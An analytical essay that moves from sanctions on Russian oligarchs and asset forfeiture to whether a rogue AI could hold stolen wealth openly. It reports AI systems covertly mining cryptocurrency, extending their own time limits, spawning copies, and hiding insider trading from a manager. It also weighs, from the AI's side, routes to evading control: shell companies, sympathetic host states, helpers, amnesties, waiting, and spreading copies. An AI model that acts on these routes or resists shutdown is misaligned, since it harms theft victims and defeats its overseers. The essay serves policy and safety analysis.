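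Yulia Navalnaya, who leads the Anti-Corruption Foundation her late husband founded, said the decision showed that "money still speaks louder than principles". She contrasted it with the treatment of poorer Russian exiles, who may be refused visas and bank accounts. Her colleague Leonid Volkov objected that Fridman had done nothing to deserve removal, and said he had long wanted clear and transparent rules. Volkov's criticism is the more practical one, because if a man can get off the list by condemning the war, staying silent or finding a friendly government, sanctions give him little reason to break with the Kremlin.

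The three-year extension makes such bargains rarer. The list will come up for renewal once by September 2029, instead of six times under the old timetable. When an expiry date is near, a single government can threaten to let the whole list lapse. The rest of the time, any government can block a removal, because the sanctions continue unless all 27 agree to change them. The longer period therefore helps countries such as Latvia and hurts people who hope to do what Usmanov did.

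It may also make court victories more useful. Abramovich's latest case took almost eighteen months from the first renewal he challenged, so a similar judgment could now come while the disputed decision is still in force. But judges upheld his sanctions partly because governments reviewed them periodically, and other listed people may now argue that once every three years is not often enough.

### German Khan stays listed

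In March 2022, Britain and the EU froze the assets of German Khan, who founded Alfa Group with Fridman. Khan lost his challenge to the EU sanctions in the General Court in June 2025 and his appeal in the EU's top court in November 2026, as The Moscow Times' *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan’s Sanctions Appeal* (2026) reported.

One dispute is over whether Khan really gave up a business. In 2022 he, Fridman and two partners sold their stakes in the investment firm A1 to its chief executive, Alexander Fain, for a total of 100,000 roubles, about $1,200. Fain said the firm's debts exceeded its assets, and a valuer had put its worth at one rouble. England's High Court found that the valuation had left out $20 million in legal claims, £4 million A1 had lodged with a court and £1 million its lawyers held. The High Court suggested that the former owners might still be in control.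 In September 2026 the EU called the sale a sham in its updated reasons for listing Khan.

Fridman sold his stake in the same deal and left the list that month. They may differ in ways the published reasons don't show, but the obvious difference is that Fridman had a government willing to argue for him.

### Frozen and forfeited money

In March 2023 a task force of the G7 countries, Australia and the European Commission announced that its members had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. This excludes the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly $300 billion, which belong to the state. A few people account for much of the total. If the task force counted the assets that Jersey connects with Abramovich, he alone accounted for about an eighth of the $58 billion.

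Governments have permanently taken very little of this frozen wealth. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine $5.4 million that it had forfeited from Konstantin Malofeyev, a businessman whom prosecutors accused of evading sanctions. It also sought to take the yacht Amadea, which American officials valued at about $300 million and linked to Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned billionaire. Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the state oil company Rosneft, said he owned it. In March 2025 a New York judge rejected his claim, which allowed the government to take the yacht and put it up for auction.

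Together these two cases come to about half of 1 percent of $58 billion. Other countries have forfeited smaller amounts, so the true share is somewhat higher, but still very small. By comparison, British agencies had permanently recovered 29 percent of the money they froze in bank accounts on suspicion of crime between 2018 and 2025, by Spotlight on Corruption's count.

The main reason for the difference is that the British agencies already suspected the money came from crime, whereas a sanctions listing doesn't require a crime. Prosecutors who want to confiscate a sanctioned man's villa therefore have to build a case almost from the beginning, often with the evidence in Russia. In both American cases, prosecutors avoided this problem by accusing the owners of breaking sanctions rather than of making their fortunes illegally, and so relied on recent payments that had passed through American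 banks.

Some governments want to make forfeiture easier. In 2024 the EU required its members to treat evading sanctions as a crime, including when a listed person hides his assets. Canada changed its law in 2022 so that a court could forfeit sanctioned property without proof of any crime. The government's first target was $26 million held by a company that it said Abramovich owned. Ukraine gave its anti-corruption court a similar power in the same year.

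Laws that let governments confiscate frozen assets are attractive because the money could help rebuild Ukraine, but they make a reversible measure permanent without the trial that normally justifies confiscation. They also weaken sanctions as a bargaining tool, because someone whose money has been confiscated can no longer hope to get it back by changing his behaviour.

### Prince Group and Chen Zhi

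The largest recent attempt to take a private fortune began with alleged crime by Chen Zhi. Born in China, he built Prince Group into one of Cambodia's biggest conglomerates, with interests in property and banking. He became a Cambodian citizen and received the title of *neak oknha*, a royal honour for people who make large donations to the country. He also advised two prime ministers, Hun Sen and his son Hun Manet, and his foundation paid for scholarships.

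In October 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that Prince Group ran compounds across Cambodia where captive workers befriended strangers online and persuaded them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. Prosecutors also filed a civil action to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the US government already held. The bitcoin was worth more than a quarter as much as all the assets the task force had frozen from sanctioned Russians.

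The US Treasury sanctioned Prince Group as a criminal organisation on the same day. Britain imposed sanctions over the alleged abuse of workers and froze 19 properties in London, including a £12 million mansion and an office building worth about £100 million. The group denied that it or Chen had done anything illegal.

His standing in Cambodia collapsed within three months. Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong seized or froze assets linked to the group. Cambodia revoked his citizenship in December, then arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China at China's request. Cambodia's central bank also ordered his bank into liquidation. His title and advisory posts had probably helped him while the allegations were local, but the government had little reason to stand by him once the allegations threatened its relations with the United States and China.

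He is unlikely to stand trial in the United States now that he has been sent to China, because the two countries have no extradition treaty. The forfeiture case can continue without a criminal trial because it is a lawsuit against the bitcoin. Prosecutors must still connect the coins to the alleged fraud, and other people can claim them. A Chinese cybersecurity agency has accused American government hackers of stealing the bitcoin in 2020. When prosecutors announced the case, they did not explain how the government had obtained the coins.

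The bitcoin's value has also changed. Chen's alleged holdings would be worth about $10.6 billion at the 2026 price Daodu used for Britain's seized bitcoin.

If the United States lifted its sanctions on Chen, he wouldn't get the bitcoin back, because the forfeiture action doesn't depend on the sanctions. Similarly, Jersey's investigation of Abramovich could continue even if every government delisted him. Usmanov and Fridman, by contrast, needed only a political agreement to regain the use of any assets the EU had frozen.

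## Whether an AI could openly hold what it gained illicitly

Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman already owned their money, so they needed only a political bargain to escape EU sanctions. An AI that took money without permission would not legally own it, and under present law it could not acquire ownership. It would also have to hide, because its developer or a government could shut it down.

People who worry about rogue AI, meaning AI that pursues its own goals outside human control, often count its illegitimacy as a handicap. An AI in hiding can't sue a supplier who cheats it, and it loses most of what it has if someone finds it. If it could one day hold its gains openly, the handicap would be temporary and theft would pay better. Suppose $100 million in stolen money is worth only $40 million to an AI that must stay hidden. With an even chance of later holding all the money openly, the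 theft is worth $70 million to it on average.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had expected the lack of legal legitimacy to limit rogue AIs but found no decisive barrier to their spread. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* compares a rogue AI to an employee who goes rogue with $100 million of a trillion-dollar hedge fund's money. Even if his money doubled every year relative to the fund's, he would need about 13 years to catch up. But he also knows how the fund beats the market, and a rogue AI is likewise valuable in itself.

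An AI that earned its money honestly would be in a better position than one that stole it. A cloud company would readily cut off a customer it caught hacking, but would find it harder to justify cutting off one that broke no laws and paid its bills. Even if an AI that stole later behaved well, its past theft would justify shutting it down.

### The law in late 2026

No country gives AI systems general legal personhood. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could grant it, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Companies, temples and a river are already legal persons, so being human isn't a requirement. Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia in 2017, but Chesterman dismisses that as a publicity stunt.

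Software can already make contracts, but only for someone else. American law treats a trading program's order as coming from the program's user, so an order placed by an AI with no user would bind no one.

Several American states have banned AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports bans in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and bills in 12 states since 2022. Tennessee's governor signed its ban in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would exclude AI from the definition of a "person" and declare it non-sentient. In September a Kentucky legislator announced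 a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

These bans change little today, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Judges were unlikely to do that anyway. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, studied American decisions since 1809 on which artificial entities count as legal persons, and found that the courts' approach does not support including AI. A later legislature can repeal the bans, and an animal-rights group has challenged Utah's law in court, so The Regulatory Review overstates its case when it objects that the lack of expiry dates closes the question permanently.

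In Argentina, by contrast, President Javier Milei's government proposed "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would run and which could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous kind would need a human representative for some acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The plan met objections about liability and money laundering at a Senate hearing in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

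The government retreated in August, when its leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that a human or a legal person would have to answer for every automated company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) reported that Milei was still promising limited liability for AI companies on a visit to New York in late September. Even under the original plan, the company, not the AI that ran it, would have owned the assets.

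### Controlling a wallet and owning its contents

Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move its coins. The network checks the key, not the identity of the user, so a program can control a wallet as easily as a person can. The program then possesses the coins in practice, but courts decide ownership by who has the best legal claim.

In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex and moved about 120,000 bitcoin into a wallet he controlled. American investigators found the keys in 2022 and seized about 94,000 of the coins, and in 2025 a court ordered their return to Bitfinex. Lichtenstein had sole control of the coins for years but never gained title to them. Conversely, someone who loses the key to a wallet can still own the coins in it, even though nobody can move them.

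An AI with a wallet can pay anyone who will accept its cryptocurrency, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an AI agent can't use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements unless a legal entity sponsors it.

Even when people freely give money to a chatbot, only a person or an organisation can legally own it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, and admirers later sent it cryptocurrency worth far more. News reports called the chatbot a millionaire, but Ayrey looked after the wallet and planned a non-profit organisation to hold the assets.

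Even a rogue AI's honest earnings would probably belong to someone else. Salib and Goldstein note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them. According to Chesterman, some scholars compare AI to a Roman slave with a *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master owned. On that analogy, a developer could claim whatever its rogue AI had earned.

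*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that when nobody can trace an AI's developer, the right to what the AI produces could go to whoever first takes possession of it, because that person can pay taxes and bear liability. This rule suits things that have no owner, so it would not apply to stolen money, which still belongs to the victim.

### Bayern's company without people

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in the 2010s that existing company law might give an AI most of the benefits of ownership. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can write most of its internal rules.

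Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, describes a version in which someone sets up two companies, puts an AI system in control of each, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws. Both companies are still legal persons, but no human owns or runs either of them. The AI is still legally a thing, but it decides what to do with the money the company owns. Even a program that made decisions at random could fill the same position.

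The argument may fail in court. Many American LLC laws dissolve a company that has gone 90 days without a member, and two companies that own each other satisfy that rule only formally. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, has argued that Bayern misreads the statutes, and a judge could well conclude that legislators assumed there would be people somewhere in the structure. English law is clearer because it requires every company to have at least one human director. The American bans on AI personhood don't address whether a non-person can run a company.

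Other objections concern what would happen if the argument succeeded. Yampolskiy points out that companies do not die and can spend unlimited sums on American politics. A human fortune gets divided among heirs, but an AI's company could accumulate money indefinitely and use it to finance politicians. Lynn LoPucki warned in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) that such companies would appeal to criminals, and that states competing for incorporation business would be slow to ban them.

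The company offers only limited protection for stolen money, because the victims could trace the money into its accounts, just as they could trace it into a thief's shares. The company would be safe from their claims only if it had paid fair value without knowing about the theft, and a court would have to decide what a company knows when software runs it.

Singapore's highest court has dealt with an easier case. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading software owned by the firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The court ruled for B2C2 in 2020. It considered what the programmer had known, because the software only followed fixed instructions. That test doesn't work if a system learns for itself that money is stolen, years after its programmer stopped working on it. A court would have good reason to consider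 what the system itself knew, because ignoring it would make AI-run companies ideal buyers of stolen goods.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to let advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them. Their aim is human safety, and their argument does not depend on AIs being conscious.

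They think present law pushes humans and AIs into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it no longer has them. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, with the humans' payoff first in each pair and the AI's second.

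| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise not to switch it off would not be credible, because humans could break it as AIs became more capable. A contract between humans and the AI not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

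Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small bargains. Humans might give an AI computing power to use as it likes in return for a cure for a disease. Contract rights would make such deals enforceable, and property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. If peaceful trade added 10 to each side's payoff in the example, each would get 13 by staying peaceful, and neither would give that up to get 5 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for a long time. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave some work to them, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere.

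The peace in the same example would be fragile. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the peace depends on each side believing that the other will keep trading. And if an AI became strong enough to gain 50 by attacking, trade worth 13 would not restrain it.

The arrangement is also weak because humans might break their promises. Salib and Goldstein reject a right not to be switched off partly because humans can't commit to honouring it, but legislators could also repeal an AI's property rights once it had become rich. They reply that trade gives both sides a continuing reason to keep to the arrangement. Russian oligarchs had similar protection, but only while the country's rulers needed them.

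In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel (2026) argues against AI personhood. One objection is that a company could create an AI person, have it take risks the company didn't want to take itself, and let it fail when things went wrong. Chesterman shares this worry and adds that making an AI pay for the harm it does is an "empty formality" if it owns nothing. Brakel also doubts that a fine would deter an AI as it deters a person.

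Supporters reply that the present system has gaps too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that it can be hard to hold a human founder liable for what autonomous agents do. An AI Frontiers article argues that an AI that needs money and computing power to reach its goals might well respond to losing them, even if it feels nothing. But the same article warns that rights to own property and control companies might help a rogue AI accumulate wealth, though a powerful enough system might do that without any legal status.

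### Whether new rights would cover old thefts

The right to own property does not include a right to keep stolen property. Companies can own almost anything, but courts still make them return stolen money. If a legislature let AIs own property from 2030, an AI could keep what it earned after that date, but the victims of a theft in 2028 would still own what it had taken from them. Legal recognition might even make the AI's position worse, because the victims could then sue it directly.

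Salib and Goldstein's case for trade gives no reason to treat stolen money differently, because they want bargains that leave both sides better off, and theft leaves the victim worse off.

A gap in English law could help the AI. The law sets no time limit on a victim's claim against a thief, but it defines theft as something a person does. If an AI took the money while it was legally a thing, and no human had used it to steal, a court would have to decide whether there had been a theft. If it decided there had been no theft, an ordinary time limit might apply. Parliament could close the gap in one sentence, and probably would, because otherwise victims of an AI would have less protection than victims of a human thief.

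An AI could be more certain of keeping past gains if a government offered it an amnesty or a settlement, as governments have offered people. Suppose an AI has hidden $100 million and expects to get $20 million worth of use from it, after allowing for the risk of discovery. If it could keep 30 percent by coming forward, it would do better to accept the $30 million. The victims would get back $70 million they might otherwise never recover, and the authorities would learn where the system was.

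But the same offer makes stealing more attractive to the next AI, which can now count on $30 million instead of $20 million. Britain has let suspects keep a share of disputed assets, but it can also jail people, which makes theft less attractive even when they might keep some of the money. An offer to an AI would be safer if it were made once, without warning, and covered only thefts already committed. Even then, other AIs might reasonably expect a second offer.

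### Known cases of AI systems taking resources

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency although nobody had asked it to. The researchers were training the agent, called ROME, to carry out tasks on computers when security alerts showed suspicious activity from their training servers. ROME had diverted some of the processors to mining, which slowed the team's work and raised its costs. In response, the researchers tightened the restrictions on the agent's environment and added safety training.

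In 2024 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported a milder case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it made its program keep starting new copies of itself until a person had to step in.

In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave it a tip about a merger. The model had been told that insider trading was forbidden, but it often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

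These cases show that a system can take resources without being told to. They provide almost no evidence about conversion, because the humans in charge controlled the computers and could stop the behaviour. ROME never had to persuade a bank or a court that the proceeds belonged to it. It's also unclear how far any of these systems had a lasting aim of getting rich, since extra processors or a longer deadline could just be a means of finishing a task.

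### What human holders had and an AI lacks

The human holders who succeeded relied on some combination of the following.

| | What human holders relied on | What an AI could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Title | State sales, share registers, retroactive laws | Nothing in its own name |
| Usefulness | Oil, railways and jobs | Possibly much more, including its own abilities |
| Political protection | Money, media and loyalty | Work that a government wants |
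| Good works | Gifts of money they legally owned | Gifts it could direct but not legally make |
| Intermediaries | Lawyers and bankers bound by contract | Helpers it can't take to court |
| Passing time | Time limits, innocent heirs and fading memories | Patience, but no innocent heirs |

Legal title makes the greatest difference. John D. Rockefeller owned his shares when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, and Vladimir Potanin got his from the Russian government. Both could concentrate on defending property that the law already recognised as theirs. An AI is closer to the director who stole $10 million from his company, but unlike him it could not legally own even things bought with honest money.

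Someone else could still come to hold the stolen property lawfully. If an AI paid an unsuspecting supplier with stolen money, the supplier could often keep it. The money would then have gained legitimate standing, but the AI would have only what it had bought.

An AI could be more useful than any oligarch. It might design medicines or run factories better than the people it replaced. Usefulness helped human owners a little in Timothy Frye's experiment with Russian businesspeople.

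But it also made their companies worth taking, and an AI would itself be worth taking too. When the Russian state took Yukos, it got the oil fields but not Mikhail Khodorkovsky's talent for business. A government that seized an AI along with its company might get the talent as well. It could keep the benefits by making the AI work for its lawful owner, without accepting the AI's claim to anything. The AI would be safer if its work depended on its willing cooperation and nobody could retrain it to cooperate.

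### Finding a state to protect it

A small country might have good reason to shelter a capable AI. If the system added $3 billion a year to an economy of $30 billion, few investors could offer the government as much, and Milei's efforts to attract AI companies suggest that some leaders would be interested. A host state could also pass a law recognising the AI's property, which no private helper could do. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI legal personality, others would probably recognise it.

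That expectation is more convincing for an ordinary AI business than for an AI known to have stolen. Victims in other countries would press their governments to get their money back, and some American states now forbid recognizing AI as a person. Foreign banks could refuse to deal with the host country. Cambodia gave up Chen Zhi within three months of American charges against him, despite his ties to its leaders, and a rogue AI would frighten other governments far more than a property tycoon accused of fraud does. If sanctions cost the host $5 billion a year, it would lose $2 billion more than it gained from sheltering the system.

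A powerful state would be harder to pressure. Russia still shelters many people whom Western governments have sanctioned, and a government that saw the AI as a military asset might withstand intense pressure to keep it. But that government would also be strong enough to seize the AI, and the AI would have no way to enforce the government's promises. An oligarch in that position can flee to London and ask the courts there for help. An AI might move too, but English judges would not hear a claim in its name.

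Bidzina Ivanishvili avoided this problem in Georgia by winning power himself. An AI cannot stand for election. It could finance candidates, but they would hold the legal power, and the AI would again depend on them to keep a promise.

### Gifts and helpers

Rockefeller's gifts improved his standing slowly, and nobody disputed that the money was his to give. A charity that received stolen money from an AI would have to return it if the victim claimed it. An AI could avoid this problem by donating work instead of money, for example by finding treatments and publishing them for free.

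People might be grateful for the treatments without wanting the AI to own property. In a June 2026 poll quoted by Brakel, 77 percent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, and only 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Opinion could change as people get used to such systems, but Frye found that good works only partly made up for a seriously illegal privatisation, even though his respondents accepted that a human being could own a factory.

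People would also suspect the motives of an AI known to have committed a crime, as they do with human donors, and they may judge it more harshly than a human if it seems to be bargaining for its freedom.

People with illicit fortunes have paid lawyers, bankers and publicists to speak for them. An AI could offer to pay such advisers too, but it could not legally be their client, because a contract needs two legal persons. If it asked someone to hold property for it, that person would have the legal title and could keep the property, and the AI could not sue to recover it. Even a human who can sue may lose, as Boris Berezovsky did when a London judge rejected his claim that Roman Abramovich held an interest in Sibneft for him.

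The helper would also take a risk, because anyone who knowingly handles stolen money may be committing a crime, whether or not the thief is human. An AI might find people who were loyal to it or shared its goals, but the more helpers it needed, the more people could report it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that would let a machine check that an identified legal person is responsible for each AI agent, without learning who that person is. If banks and suppliers adopted it, honest businesses could refuse to deal with agents that had no such person. A rogue AI that wanted to trade openly would then need someone willing to be responsible for its conduct, and that person would have good reason to ask about its past.

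### Patience and copies

An AI does not age, so it could wait for victims to die and politicians to lose interest. It could wait 60 years, longer than most human careers, while $10 million at 5 percent interest grew to about $187 million. The Rockefellers became respectable over a similar period.

Waiting has drawbacks for an AI that it did not have for the Rockefellers. New AI models quickly overtake old ones, so a system that hid for ten years might still have its money but only abilities that nobody needed. The investigators looking for it would also have better AI by then. Many cryptocurrency payments stay on a public record, and such records helped investigators catch Lichtenstein more than five years after his theft. The passage of time also does not give the original thief legal title to stolen property, however long the thief lives.

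Time made family fortunes legitimate largely because new people inherited the money. Nelson Rockefeller, for example, was born in 1908, so nobody could accuse him of making secret deals with railroads in 1872. An AI's closest equivalent to an heir is a copy. A copy with the same memories and goals would know about the theft and would presumably have done the same thing, so there is little reason to treat it as innocent. A newer system, trained separately and given the money, would have a better claim to innocence, but the law would still treat it as someone who had paid nothing for stolen property.

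Copying protects an AI against being shut down, because destroying one copy leaves the others running. But it also makes it more likely that at least one copy will be discovered. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is exposed is then about 63 percent. If investigators can use that copy to find the rest, the group is in much more danger than a single copy would have been. Copies of the same system might avoid detection or make mistakes together, which would bring the figure closer to 1 percent, but one mistake could then expose them all.

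Copies that had stolen nothing would suffer too. A convicted thief's brother can still open a bank account, but if one copy of an AI steals, every business that uses the same model has reason to wonder whether its own copy would, and the developer may retrain or withdraw them all. Some copies might hold honest earnings by then, under whatever rights the law had given them. A court would have to decide whether each copy was a separate owner or all of them were one owner, liable to repay what any of them took.
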